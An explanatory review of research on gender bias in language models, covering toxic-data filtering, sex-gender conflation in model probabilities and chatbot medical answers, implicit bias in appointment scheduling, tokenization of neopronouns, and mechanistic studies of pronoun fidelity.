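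Removing hostile text from training data may make a model worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues gave each of their models further training in detecting toxic language. The models trained on the most heavily filtered version of C4 scored 5.2% lower on average across four tests. Most of the loss came from two sets of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. On one of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a test of hostility towards 13 groups, it fell by less than a point. Filtering would therefore probably weaken a moderation tool for disguised misogyny more than one for obvious slurs.

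In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, up to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the output less toxic.

One method, called steering, depends on how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept as a direction in the model's internal numbers, then push those numbers away from it while the model writes. This works badly if the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for something harmless, because the push changes both. Li and colleagues measured this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

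E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, and v(j) is the direction for any other concept. A value of 0 means that concept i overlaps with no other concept, and a value of 1 means that its direction lies along the same line as another concept's. In a tiny test model, entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare pattern. They expected the same for toxicity, which would make a model trained on more toxic examples easier to correct.

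The table compares the versions with no 4chan text and with 10%. The scores measure the toxicity of the models' replies to ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
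| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The weak steering result is more useful, because weak steering did less damage and still reduced toxicity further than strong steering did for the other model. Training on preferred answers, a standard step in making a chatbot, also helped, so the benefit isn't limited to an unusual technique.

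This is good evidence against assuming that the least toxic training text produces the least toxic chatbot. Developers of commercial models can't simply copy this method, because Olmo-1B learned from at most 26 billion tokens, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment. The uncorrected model would also produce more abuse. Developers can keep the toxic text already in their data without adding more. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team labelled toxic text instead of deleting it and used the labels at a later stage.

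### Hostility and wrong pronouns

These experiments measured toxicity, sentiment or job stereotypes. None tested whether a model uses the right pronoun for someone, so they can't show that hostile text causes misgendering.

Hostile text could plausibly lead a chatbot to misgender people. Writers who reject transgender people's identities often refuse to use their pronouns, and a model trained on many pages by such writers could learn that "he" is a likely word after a description of a transgender woman. *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) suggests a broader route. It states the expectation that a model trained on sexist language, which divides people into two genders, will treat gender as binary.

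Researchers could test the effect of hostile pages directly by training one copy of a model with them and one without, then comparing the two copies' pronoun fidelity. Toxicity scores can't replace that test, because a sentence can misgender someone without being rude. "Anna is transgender, and he starts work on Monday" contains no insult, so a toxicity filter would probably keep it.

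## Do language models treat gender as if it were biological sex?

The debiasing method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* removed the link between "woman" and "homemaker" but kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer, a choice that critics call sex-gender conflation. Later language models also link gender to sex, and larger models do so more consistently. It is harder to tell whether they have only learned that most people with ovaries are women or treat gender and sex as the same thing.

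### Words that stayed gendered

The debiasing method needed a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "king", so that it could keep their gender and remove it from all other words. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 26,377 common words and phrases, picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained a word like "female" or "husband", and made the final choice by hand. Most of the 218 words they chose refer to people or animals, but the list also includes "uterus", "estrogen", "testosterone", "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer".

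Paid online workers seemed to agree with that choice. The researchers asked ten of them to judge each analogy their software produced. All ten accepted "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as appropriate, and none called it a stereotype. Nine of ten said pairing "she" with sewing and "he" with carpentry was a stereotype.

The paper describes the list as partly subjective. It keeps "beard" and "estrogen" on the list while noting that some women have beards and that men have small amounts of estrogen. It does not discuss transgender people among the exceptions, and it states that only women breastfeed.

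Most people with ovarian cancer are women, and a search engine that has learned this link can give more useful results. But accuracy alone can't justify the link, because it would also justify the one between "he" and "computer programmer". Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the argument from accuracy and still recommended neutrality wherever possible, since software can amplify stereotypes. They made an exception for ovarian cancer because they counted it as female by definition, and Hafner and colleagues object to that definition.

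Whether a model has learned a statistic or a definition matters when someone doesn't fit the usual pattern. Suppose a user mentions that a man has ovarian cancer. A model that has learned that ovarian cancer patients are usually women can accept this and keep calling him "he". If it treats being a woman as part of the definition, it might switch to "she" or assume that the user made a mistake. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper about software that guesses people's gender, describes transgender people as a "non-negligible" part of the population, so such cases will come up.

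Health services make a similar mistake without AI. According to *Oncological needs in transgender patients*, cancer-screening programmes in Italy often send invitations based on sex at birth and miss transgender people who have legally changed their gender, presumably because their official records then show only the new gender. A transgender man with a cervix might therefore never receive an invitation.

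### "The person who has testosterone is"

Hafner and colleagues tested 16 language models for the link between gender and sex: four versions of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, four of Llama, and two Mistral models. They range from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters. All are pretrained models that anyone can download, not finished chatbots.

The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability it assigned to each of seven endings. The beginnings covered ten sex characteristics in five pairs: male and female, penis and vagina, prostate and uterus, testosterone and estrogen, and XY and XX chromosomes. The endings were "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". "Genderqueer" is a broad term for genders outside the usual two, and some Indigenous people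 in North America use the term "two-spirit".

As a baseline, they also measured 47 words unrelated to people, nearly all nouns, including "windscreen", "courthouse" and "pepperoni". If a model has learned that "nonbinary" describes a person, it should give that word a higher probability than "courthouse".

To compare two probabilities, the researchers used the log probability ratio (LPR):

LPR = log P(A) − log P(B)

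P(A) and P(B) are the two probabilities. The log ratio is positive if A is more probable, negative if B is, and zero if they are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "a woman" a probability of 0.02 after "The person who has estrogen is" and 0.005 after "The person who has testosterone is". "A woman" is four times as probable after the estrogen prompt, so the log ratio is log 0.02 − log 0.005 = log 4, or about 1.39 using natural logarithms. If the hormone made no difference, the log ratio would be zero.

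Of the seven gender terms, every model gave the highest probability to "a man" or "a woman" in every context. The largest Llama model and Mixtral, the larger of the two Mistral models, gave the conventional answer in all ten contexts, "a man" for the male characteristics and "a woman" for the female ones. The largest versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 did so in most contexts.

In the largest T5 model, all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were consistently less probable than the median random noun, as were "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in Mixtral. Hafner and colleagues suggest that T5 may not have learned that these terms refer to people. Part of the reason may be that T5 was trained on C4, whose blocklist removed every page containing the word "sex", though the study did not test this.

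The researchers also combined each model's results into one score, which is meant to be higher when a model favours conventional combinations of sex and gender. The score rose from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and score (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). The larger models were mostly newer and had different training data, so size may not be the only cause. But within each of the five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

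### Problems with the combined score

Hafner and colleagues interpret a score above zero as a sign that a model conflates sex and gender. The formula printed in their paper does not support that reading:

Score = (1/7) × Σ δ(g, s) × log P(g after s)

Here g is one of the seven gender terms and s is one of the ten sex characteristics. The factor δ is +1 for a conventional pair, such as "a man" after "testosterone", and −1 for any other pair. Each characteristic has one conventional gender term and six unconventional ones, so δ is +1 for 10 of the pairs in the sum and −1 for the other 60. A model that gave every gender term a probability of 0.01 in every context would not distinguish conventional pairs from unconventional ones, but it would still score −50 × log 0.01 / 7, or about 33.

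The published scores are far too low to have come from this formula, because many of the probabilities in the study were below one in a billion. The researchers probably averaged the conventional and unconventional pairs separately and subtracted one average from the other. In that case, a model that gave every term the same probability would score zero. The exact calculation is uncertain, partly because one caption refers to six gender terms while the text has seven.

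Even a difference between averages would reflect both conflation and how rare each term is. "A man" and "a woman" are common phrases, while "two-spirit" is rare. A model that ignored sex characteristics might always give "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 0.01 each and the other five terms 0.0001 each. With natural logarithms, its conventional pairs would average −4.6 and its unconventional pairs −8.4, so it would score 3.8, higher than Mixtral.

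Comparing the same ending after two different beginnings, as in the estrogen example, is better because the rarity of the ending cancels out. Hafner and colleagues also made this comparison and found that "a man" was usually more probable after a male characteristic and "a woman" after a female one, more consistently so in larger models. The main finding about model size therefore holds up, but the rise from 0.42 to 3.22 doesn't show how much stronger the link became.

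Word length affects the comparison between gender terms and random nouns. If a word is split into several tokens, the researchers multiply the probabilities of its parts, so three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.001. They chose nouns of 9 to 13 letters, which helps, but a long noun can still be a single token while a gender term of the same length is three. Grammar favors the gender terms. "The person who has testosterone is courthouse" isn't a proper sentence, so the gender terms should easily have had higher probabilities than most of the nouns.

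The right probabilities are also unclear. Most people with a prostate are men, so a model that predicted text perfectly would probably also rank "a man" first. Hafner notes that a cisgender woman with polycystic ovary syndrome, a transgender woman, or an intersex person (someone born with sex characteristics that don't fit the usual male or female pattern) might have elevated testosterone without being a man. This is a good reason not to treat "a man" as certain, but ranking the endings doesn't show whether a model treats it as certain or only likely. A better test would state both the person's gender and the physical trait, for example that a woman has a prostate, and check whether the model still calls her "she".

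### Links to mental illness

Hafner and colleagues also tested 110 illnesses, 40 mental and 70 physical. They compared each illness's probability after sentence beginnings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with its probability after "The person who is a man has". Word length matters less here, because the illness is the same in both sentences.

Replacing "a man" with a transgender or non-binary term generally raised the probability of mental illnesses more than physical ones. Body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on perceived flaws in their appearance, was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. GPT-2 and RoBERTa also linked women to mental illness more than to physical illness, but T5, Llama and Mixtral did not.

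The pattern was weaker in some models than in others. In the largest Llama model, the gap between mental and physical illnesses was statistically significant for only two of the six terms that the researchers compared with "a man". In the largest GPT-2 model, it was significant for all six.

Some of the results for individual illnesses mean little. For example, GPT-2 gave "coronavirus" a lower probability after the transgender and non-binary terms than after "a man", but its training text ends in 2017, before COVID-19 existed.

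Old medical writing may be one source of the association. The main American psychiatric manual listed "gender identity disorder" until 2013, when it replaced the diagnosis with "gender dysphoria", meaning distress over a mismatch between gender identity and sex. Text about the stress of discrimination could also produce the association, even if it doesn't describe transgender people as ill. The probabilities don't show which kind of text the models learned it from.

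Hafner and colleagues worry that a medical tool built on such a model could blame a transgender patient's physical symptoms on mental illness. They did not test this, but a large study of emergency cases came closer to doing so. It found that language models recommended mental health care for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate (cited in Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*).

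### From pretrained models to chatbots

Post-training changes how a model talks about gender, so results from pretrained models may not carry over to chatbots. It could also make models more likely to conflate gender with sex. Hafner and colleagues point out that if the people paid to rate a chatbot's answers believe that sex determines gender, their ratings could reinforce that belief in the model. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

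Chatbots' explicit answers can be very different from these hidden associations. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* tested two popular chatbots with questions about trans identity from Quora. The chatbots gave pro-trans answers even to highly transphobic questions, although some of their replies were highly transphobic.

Medical questions can reveal a conflation of gender and sex that general questions about gender would not. Chang and colleagues gave 38 prompts to the May 2024 versions of four chatbots. In one, a trans man considering hormone therapy asked whether testosterone would make him infertile. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replied that testosterone suppresses sperm production and suggested freezing sperm before starting, but trans men don't produce sperm. The reply seems to rest on the assumption that a man has male anatomy, perhaps because much of what people write about testosterone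 and fertility concerns cisgender men.

This was one answer from an old model, and the chatbots also made many mistakes with other patients. Medically trained reviewers judged 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate, depending on the chatbot, when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. They did find the bias more severe when the prompt mentioned such an identity. With 21 prompts in one group and 17 in the other, the study is too small to detect modest differences.

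### Legal and medical language

QueerAF, an LGBTQIA+ publication, and the researcher Chloe Turner audited more recent models, as Parsons (2026) describes in *Revealed*. They used a reader survey to develop 168 questions about transgender people, on topics including history, safety, healthcare, policy and personal experience. They put every question to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and 94% of the 504 answers contained at least one legal or medical term.

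When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots cited biological factors alongside psychological or social ones. Turner says these answers may be accurate in a narrow sense, but argues that their apparently neutral language leaves trans life for doctors and courts to judge and ignores what trans people know about themselves.

The 94% figure is less striking than it sounds. An answer needed only one term to count, which is easy to meet, especially in a long answer, and words as general as "biological" seem to have counted. Some of the questions were about healthcare or policy, where legal and medical terms are hard to avoid. Measuring how much of each answer was legal or medical, or asking similar questions about another minority, would be more informative.

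A chatbot can also use legal or medical language without conflating sex and gender. For example, it can correctly explain the difference between sex and gender identity and still mention the Equality Act or the National Health Service. The audit may show that chatbots rely too much on institutions when they discuss transgender people, but it doesn't show that they treat gender as sex.

### Hidden associations

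In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (February 2026), Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues tested seven chatbots for associations that the chatbots don't state openly. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, two of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of xAI's Grok 3, and one of Meta's Llama 3, all since overtaken by newer models. When the researchers asked directly, the chatbots rejected the idea of giving positive traits to cisgender people and negative ones to transgender people.

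In the first experiment, the chatbots had to match words with either "cisgender" or "transgender". The words fell into eight categories, such as emotions, appearance and crime, each with 15 positive and 15 negative words. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers drew five positive and five negative words from a category. They calculated the bias for each category as

Bias = N(t) / (P(t) + N(t)) + P(c) / (P(c) + N(c)) − 1

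N(t) and P(t) are the numbers of negative and positive words that a chatbot matched with "transgender", and N(c) and P(c) are the same counts for "cisgender". If 60% of the words matched with "transgender" are negative and 60% of those matched with "cisgender" are positive, the bias is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that the chatbot matched every negative word with "transgender" and every positive word with "cisgender", and a score of 0 means no bias.

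Most scores were above zero in both English and Spanish. The bias was consistent for words about appearance, risk and honesty, among other categories.

The risk category is hard to interpret. Its negative words include "harassment", "assault" and "suicide", and many articles describe transgender people as victims of harassment. A chatbot could match these words with "transgender" without portraying transgender people as dangerous. That explanation works less well for words like "fraud" and "deceitful" in the honesty category.

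### Who gets the appointment?

In their second experiment, Hirsch and colleagues asked the same chatbots to schedule medical appointments. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 patients, each with a name, age, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. The chatbots chose between one cisgender and one transgender patient in each of 100 pairs. The researchers presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case a chatbot tended to pick whoever came first.

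The chatbots had said that they would treat both patients equally, but their choices depended on the type of appointment:

| Appointment | Usual preference | Effect of asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, tests for sexually transmitted infections, mental health crisis care | Transgender patient, in all four OpenAI and Google models | Little change, and a stronger preference in mental health |
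| Gynaecology, breast ultrasound, transvaginal ultrasound, mastectomy | Cisgender patient, in most models | Often weaker |
| Prostate examination | Cisgender patient, in most models | Often weaker |

The gynaecology results are the clearest sign of sex-gender conflation. The profiles gave each patient's sex assigned at birth, so a chatbot could infer that a trans man might need a gynaecologist. GPT-4o nevertheless chose a cisgender woman over a trans man, saying she matched the clinic's typical patient. Grok 3 made a similar choice and suggested that a different setting or specialist might suit the trans man better. Hirsch and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its choice, but in both explanations being a woman is used as a proxy for having the relevant organs.

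Hirsch and colleagues argue that the chatbots treat how common a need is in a group as a measure of how urgent it is for one patient. Most gynaecology patients are cisgender women, but a trans man with the same organs needs the same care. Llama 3 passed over a trans man for a transvaginal ultrasound partly because he might have had hormone therapy or surgery. Surgery could be relevant, since some trans men have had their uterus removed, but his profile listed none. International guidelines recommend offering transgender people who still have these organs the same cancer screening as cisgender women.

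The chatbots also had to choose a patient, whereas a human scheduler could first ask which organs each patient has or how long each has been waiting. If a cisgender woman is even slightly more likely to need an ultrasound, a chatbot that always picks the more likely patient will choose her every time, so the selection rates don't show how strong the underlying association is.

The researchers repeated the experiment with symptoms added to each profile to see whether medical information would change the chatbots' choices. A doctor had rated the symptoms of both patients in each pair as equally urgent, so there was no clinical reason to prefer either. The chatbots' preferences weakened but did not disappear.

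## How does a rare pronoun in the data become a wrong pronoun in the output?

A chatbot can write "he" about Sam even when the user has just said that Sam uses "xe". Part of the problem starts before training, when software divides the text into tokens and cuts rare pronouns into pieces. The rest arises while the model writes, because the next word depends not only on the pronoun in the user's message but also on Sam's name, Sam's job and the pronouns of other people in the text.

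### How "xem" ends up in pieces

Many popular language models get their tokens from a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance.

Suppose the sample contains only "he" ten times, "she" six times, "seem" four times and "xem" once. The first three merges are:

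| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 16 | he |
| 2 | s + he | 6 | she |
| 3 | e + m | 5 | em |

If the vocabulary is now full, "he" and "she" are single tokens, while "xem" is split into "x" and "em". Two more merges would complete "seem", and "xem" would become a single token only at the sixth merge. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but real text also has a great many words and word parts more common than "xem".

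*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) lists how BPE splits pronouns. BPE keeps every form of "he" and "she" whole except "himself" and "herself", which it splits into two tokens each. "Xem" becomes "x" and "em", and "xirself" becomes "x", "ir" and "self". (The paper uses "xir" for the possessive that other people spell "xyr".) The forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens each, and those of the neopronouns average 1.87.

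A few neopronouns, including "ve", "ver" and "vis", stay whole as single tokens, presumably because the same letters are common inside other words. A model can therefore have such a token without having learned the word as a pronoun.

Recent tokenizers still split rare text into many pieces. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer for Alibaba's Qwen3 uses about ten times as many tokens for a passage in Odia, an Indian language, as for the same passage in English.

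### What splitting does to a pronoun

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and training adjusts the embedding as the token appears in text. The pieces of a split pronoun also appear in unrelated words, so their embeddings mix information from all those words. The rest of the model must then use context to identify "x" plus "ir" as a possessive pronoun, with very few examples to learn from. Ovalle and colleagues suspected that models therefore learn less about the grammar of neopronouns, such as the fact that "xem" is an object form like "him".

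Splitting isn't always harmful. "Himself" is two tokens as well, but "self" does the same job there as in "herself" and "yourself".

Language models can handle one German neopronoun much better than another. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested whether seven models could reuse a pronoun that a text had already given. The models got the neopronoun "xier" right 67% of the time, about as often as "er" (he) and "sie" (she), but got "en" right only 23% of the time. The letters "en" are also one of the most common word endings in German, so they appear constantly in training data in another role. That may explain the gap, but the researchers didn't change how the models tokenized either pronoun, so their figures can't confirm it.

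A split pronoun also takes more than one correct prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model continuing "This letter is for" assigns a probability of 0.25 to "him" and 0.30 to "x". If "em" then has a probability of 0.6, the whole word "xem" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, so it is less likely than "him" even though "x" was more likely. The other 0.12 goes to different continuations of "x", including "xir", which would be the wrong form.

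A perfect model would give a word the same probability however the tokenizer divided it. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models fall short by comparing strings on either side of the tokenizer's vocabulary cut-off. BPE creates tokens in ranked order, and developers cut off the list at an arbitrary length. A string just inside the cut-off is about as common as one just outside it, but only the first is given to the model as a single token. A sudden drop in probability at the cut-off must therefore come from tokenization.

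Representing a string as one token instead of several made it about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million. This is close to a true experiment, but the strings were ordinary English and the models were tiny by current standards, so the effect on "xem" in a chatbot could be quite different.

### Separating splitting from scarcity

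Neopronouns are rare in the training data, and the tokenizer also splits them into pieces, so a low score doesn't show which problem caused it. Ovalle and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Each test question gave a person's name and pronouns, then a sentence with a blank, and the model chose the most probable pronoun from a list.

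The researchers counted a wrong pronoun as misgendering. They also counted case errors, where the pronoun is in the wrong form, as in "Hers went to the store". For a third measure, they put words such as "the" and "those" before the pronoun. A model that gave "the xe" a higher probability than "xe" alone was treating the pronoun like a noun.

Before retraining, the models used "xe" and its other forms correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for "he" and 56% to 76% for "she". They made case errors with "xe" 76% to 80% of the time and noun errors 85% to 95% of the time. Pronouns with more grammatical errors also had lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.45 and −0.63. But models could handle a rare pronoun badly on all three measures without one kind of error causing another.

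Splitting can't be the whole explanation either, because the model with 160 million parameters got every form wrong, including "xe" itself, which the paper lists as a single token.

The researchers then retrained the models on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced between 10% and 50% of the "he" and "she" forms with forms of "xe". Some models kept the old, split tokens, while others received a new whole token for each form of "xe", with a randomly initialized embedding. For each setup, the researchers tried retraining all of the model's parameters and retraining only its embeddings. They tried the second option because they reasoned that the rest of the model had already learned how English pronouns work.

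The table gives accuracy on "xe" and its forms after retraining with 10% of pronouns replaced:

| Version | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Split tokens, all parameters retrained | 14.5% | 15.6% | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Split tokens, only embeddings retrained | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Whole tokens, all parameters retrained | 37.8% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 45.0% |
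| Whole tokens, only embeddings retrained | 53.6% | 51.8% | 40.6% | 36.3% |

Keeping pronouns as whole tokens roughly doubled accuracy or more in models of every size. Scarcity can't explain the difference, because all the retrained models learned from the same biographies. Retraining only the embeddings worked best in the two smaller models, and retraining everything worked best in the two larger ones.

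Extra examples did little unless the tokenization also changed. In the smallest model, with pronouns split into several tokens and all parameters retrained, accuracy stayed between 10% and 15% as the share of replaced pronouns rose from 10% to 50%. With each pronoun kept as a single token and only the embeddings retrained, accuracy reached 58.4% at the 50% level, the best result in the study. This is good causal evidence that splitting pronouns contributes to misgendering, at least in small models.

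Whole tokens fixed only some of the grammar. When the team retrained every parameter of the smallest model, noun errors such as "the xe" fell to 27% with whole tokens but stayed at 89% with split ones. Case errors, where the model chose the wrong form of the pronoun, hardly differed, at 57% and 60%.

Starting each new token from a blend with the embeddings of "he" and "she" cut the smallest model's accuracy from 37.8% to 24.4% when all the parameters were retrained.

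The remedy also made the smallest model worse at common pronouns. In the run that reached 58.4%, accuracy on "he" fell from 97% to 78% and on "she" from 72% to 58%. Ovalle and colleagues argue that some loss on common pronouns is acceptable if it helps the worst-served group, and say the right balance depends on the people affected. They tested only "xe" and used software to swap the pronouns in their text, so the method might work differently for other neopronouns or in text written by people who use them.

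Larger models can sometimes handle a split pronoun without that repair. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) gave models a sentence that used a pronoun for someone, then had them fill a blank in a second sentence by choosing among four pronouns. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters chose the right form of "xe" 96% of the time, while the smallest Pythia models scored close to zero. The blank always needed the same form as the first sentence, though, so models could answer by copying, and a model that can repeat "xem" may still fail when it has to produce "xyr".

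### The stated pronoun against its rivals

When a model gets a neopronoun wrong, it usually writes a common pronoun instead. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that most models replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she", and used "they" less often than expected. Claude 4 often changed a pronoun to fit the person's apparent gender, which suggests that the gender it associated with the person influenced its output more than the pronoun in the text did.

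A chatbot can also take the wrong pronoun from another person in the text. If a passage describes a technician who uses "they" and a customer who uses "she", the next sentence about the technician should use "they". The chatbot might instead write "she", which is the customer's pronoun, or "he", which fits the stereotype of a technician.

Gautam and colleagues used passages like this to sort models' errors. They excluded cases in which the other person's pronoun was also the one the model chose for that job without any context, because the error could have come from either the passage or the model's usual choice. In 74% to 93% of the remaining errors, the model had either repeated the other person's pronoun or returned to its usual choice for the job. Larger models generally repeated the other person's pronoun more often, while smaller ones more often returned to their usual choice.

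This analysis infers causes from the answers. To test the causes directly, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, changed models' internal numbers while the models chose between "he", "she" and "they". They studied ten instruction-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They left out neopronouns because tokenizers usually split them into pieces.

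The researchers considered three mechanisms. In binding, the model links the technician to the pronoun in the text and later retrieves the two together. In recency, it repeats the latest pronoun, whoever it refers to. In stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with the job, regardless of the text.

### Swapping a model's internal numbers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Trinley and colleagues ran a model on two similar passages, copied some of these numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

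In one pair, the main passage had a technician who used "they" and a customer who used "he". The technician in the other passage used "she". If the model answered "she" for the main passage after the swap, the pronoun must have come from the copied numbers, because "she" appeared nowhere in the main passage and doesn't fit the stereotype. An algorithm learned which part of the numbers to copy for each mechanism, and the researchers built other pairs to tell the mechanisms apart.

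They did this in six of the ten models and found numbers that could change the answer for all three mechanisms. Swapping these numbers at the best layer for each produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 100% of cases. The numbers for recency were clearly distinct, while those for binding and stereotype overlapped.

These swaps are interventions, so they show that the numbers can determine the pronoun. They don't show how much a model relies on each mechanism in ordinary use, because the algorithm was trained to find swaps that worked.

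To estimate that balance, the researchers collected the probabilities that all ten models gave to each pronoun after simpler swaps, then fitted a formula to them. It gives each candidate pronoun *a* a score:

score(a) = w(G) × [a = g] + w(R, r) × [a = r] + w(S, s) × [a = s]

Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype would produce. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. The weights w measure the strength of each mechanism, and the weights for recency and stereotype can differ between pronouns. The probability of each pronoun is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all the pronouns.

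Suppose the weights are 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 0.5 for stereotype. When the model refers to the technician, who uses "they", after mentioning a customer who uses "she", the scores are 1 for "they", 2 for "she" and 0.5 for "he", which give probabilities of 23%, 63% and 14%. The model would usually misgender the technician, even though it had linked the technician to the right pronoun.

The fitted formula matched the models' probabilities closely, with similarity scores from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. Trinley and colleagues describe this as accounting for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, which makes the formula sound more complete than it is. A version with binding alone still scored between 0.70 and 0.98, so high scores are easy to reach.

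Comparing versions of the formula is more informative. In nearly all the models, removing recency and stereotype together worsened the match most. Removing binding made little difference in most models, and in OLMo's 13-billion-parameter model it improved the match from 0.953 to 0.975. The weights summarise the models' outputs, so this part of the study is weaker causal evidence than the swaps.

The term "stereotype" is also slightly misleading. The researchers defined it as the pronoun a model chose for a job without context, and the smallest OLMo model chose "he" for all 60 jobs, including nurse. That model's choices reflect a general preference for "he" that has little to do with the job.

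### Switching off attention heads

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry the pronoun to the blank. Attention heads are parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some seemed to retrieve a job and its pronoun together, while others seemed to copy the latest pronoun on its own. The researchers switched off each group in the same six models and measured accuracy again.

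In some models, a few attention heads did most of the retrieving. Switching off 11 of them reduced accuracy from 94% to 16% in OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 16% in its 7-billion-parameter model. In Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, switching off 29 reduced it from 88% to 30%. Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model, however, lost only 4 points, no more than with random heads.

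The heads that copied the latest pronoun were harder to identify because many each had a small effect. In Qwen, however, switching off a single copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that the head had been overriding the correct pronoun. Accuracy also rose in Llama, by 28 or 40 points (the paper gives both figures), but fell in the other four models. Each result comes from only 50 test passages, so the percentages are rough.

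Trinley and colleagues think that binding and stereotype both use the retrieving heads, which would explain why their numbers overlapped. If so, the same part of a model can return "they" because the text used it for the technician, or "he" because training text usually did. This is their interpretation of the two sets of results, and they did not test it separately.

These models mostly copied a recent pronoun or defaulted to a familiar one. They also linked people to their stated pronouns, but often too weakly to decide the answer. Even this link may be simple retrieval. The researchers note that it depends on the job and the pronoun appearing together in the first sentence, so a trickier passage could break it.

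The same competition probably affects "xe". Neopronouns seem to be at a disadvantage in it because their pieces start with lower probabilities and few jobs or names are associated with them. The study did not test this.

### Models that reason in writing

The study also left out reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained on worked examples, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Across six tests of pronoun use and understanding, the reasoning versions were on average 31% more accurate in relative terms. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance on the tests where Gautam could calculate chance accuracy.

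Some of the gain came from following instructions better, since most of the original models had not been trained to do so. The one that had, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, got worse at some of the tests of reusing a stated pronoun. Gautam also read 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and found plausible reasoning about who was who in 78% of them.

One model had to fill in a blank with a pronoun for Elijah, whose pronouns the prompt gave as ae/aer/aer. The model wrote that the blank needed an object form, compared "aer" with "him" and "them", and answered correctly. This looks like the grammatical knowledge that Ovalle's small models lacked, but the model could have copied "aer" from the prompt, and Gautam warns that a model's written reasoning can differ from what it relied on.

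## How often do models get a stated pronoun wrong?

Once a text has stated someone's pronoun, a model only has to reuse it. In 2023 most language models failed to do this with neopronouns. By mid-2025 the best chatbots were right about 97% of the time in short passages about one person. Accuracy falls sharply when a passage also mentions someone else, at least in the models researchers have tested this way, which are mostly older.

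### The first large test

Hossain and colleagues also built a test of whether models use a person's stated pronouns correctly. Each item gives a first name and the person's pronouns, then a short passage with a gap. In one item, Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, and the passage is "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The correct answer is "xem", but GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, filled the gap with "her".

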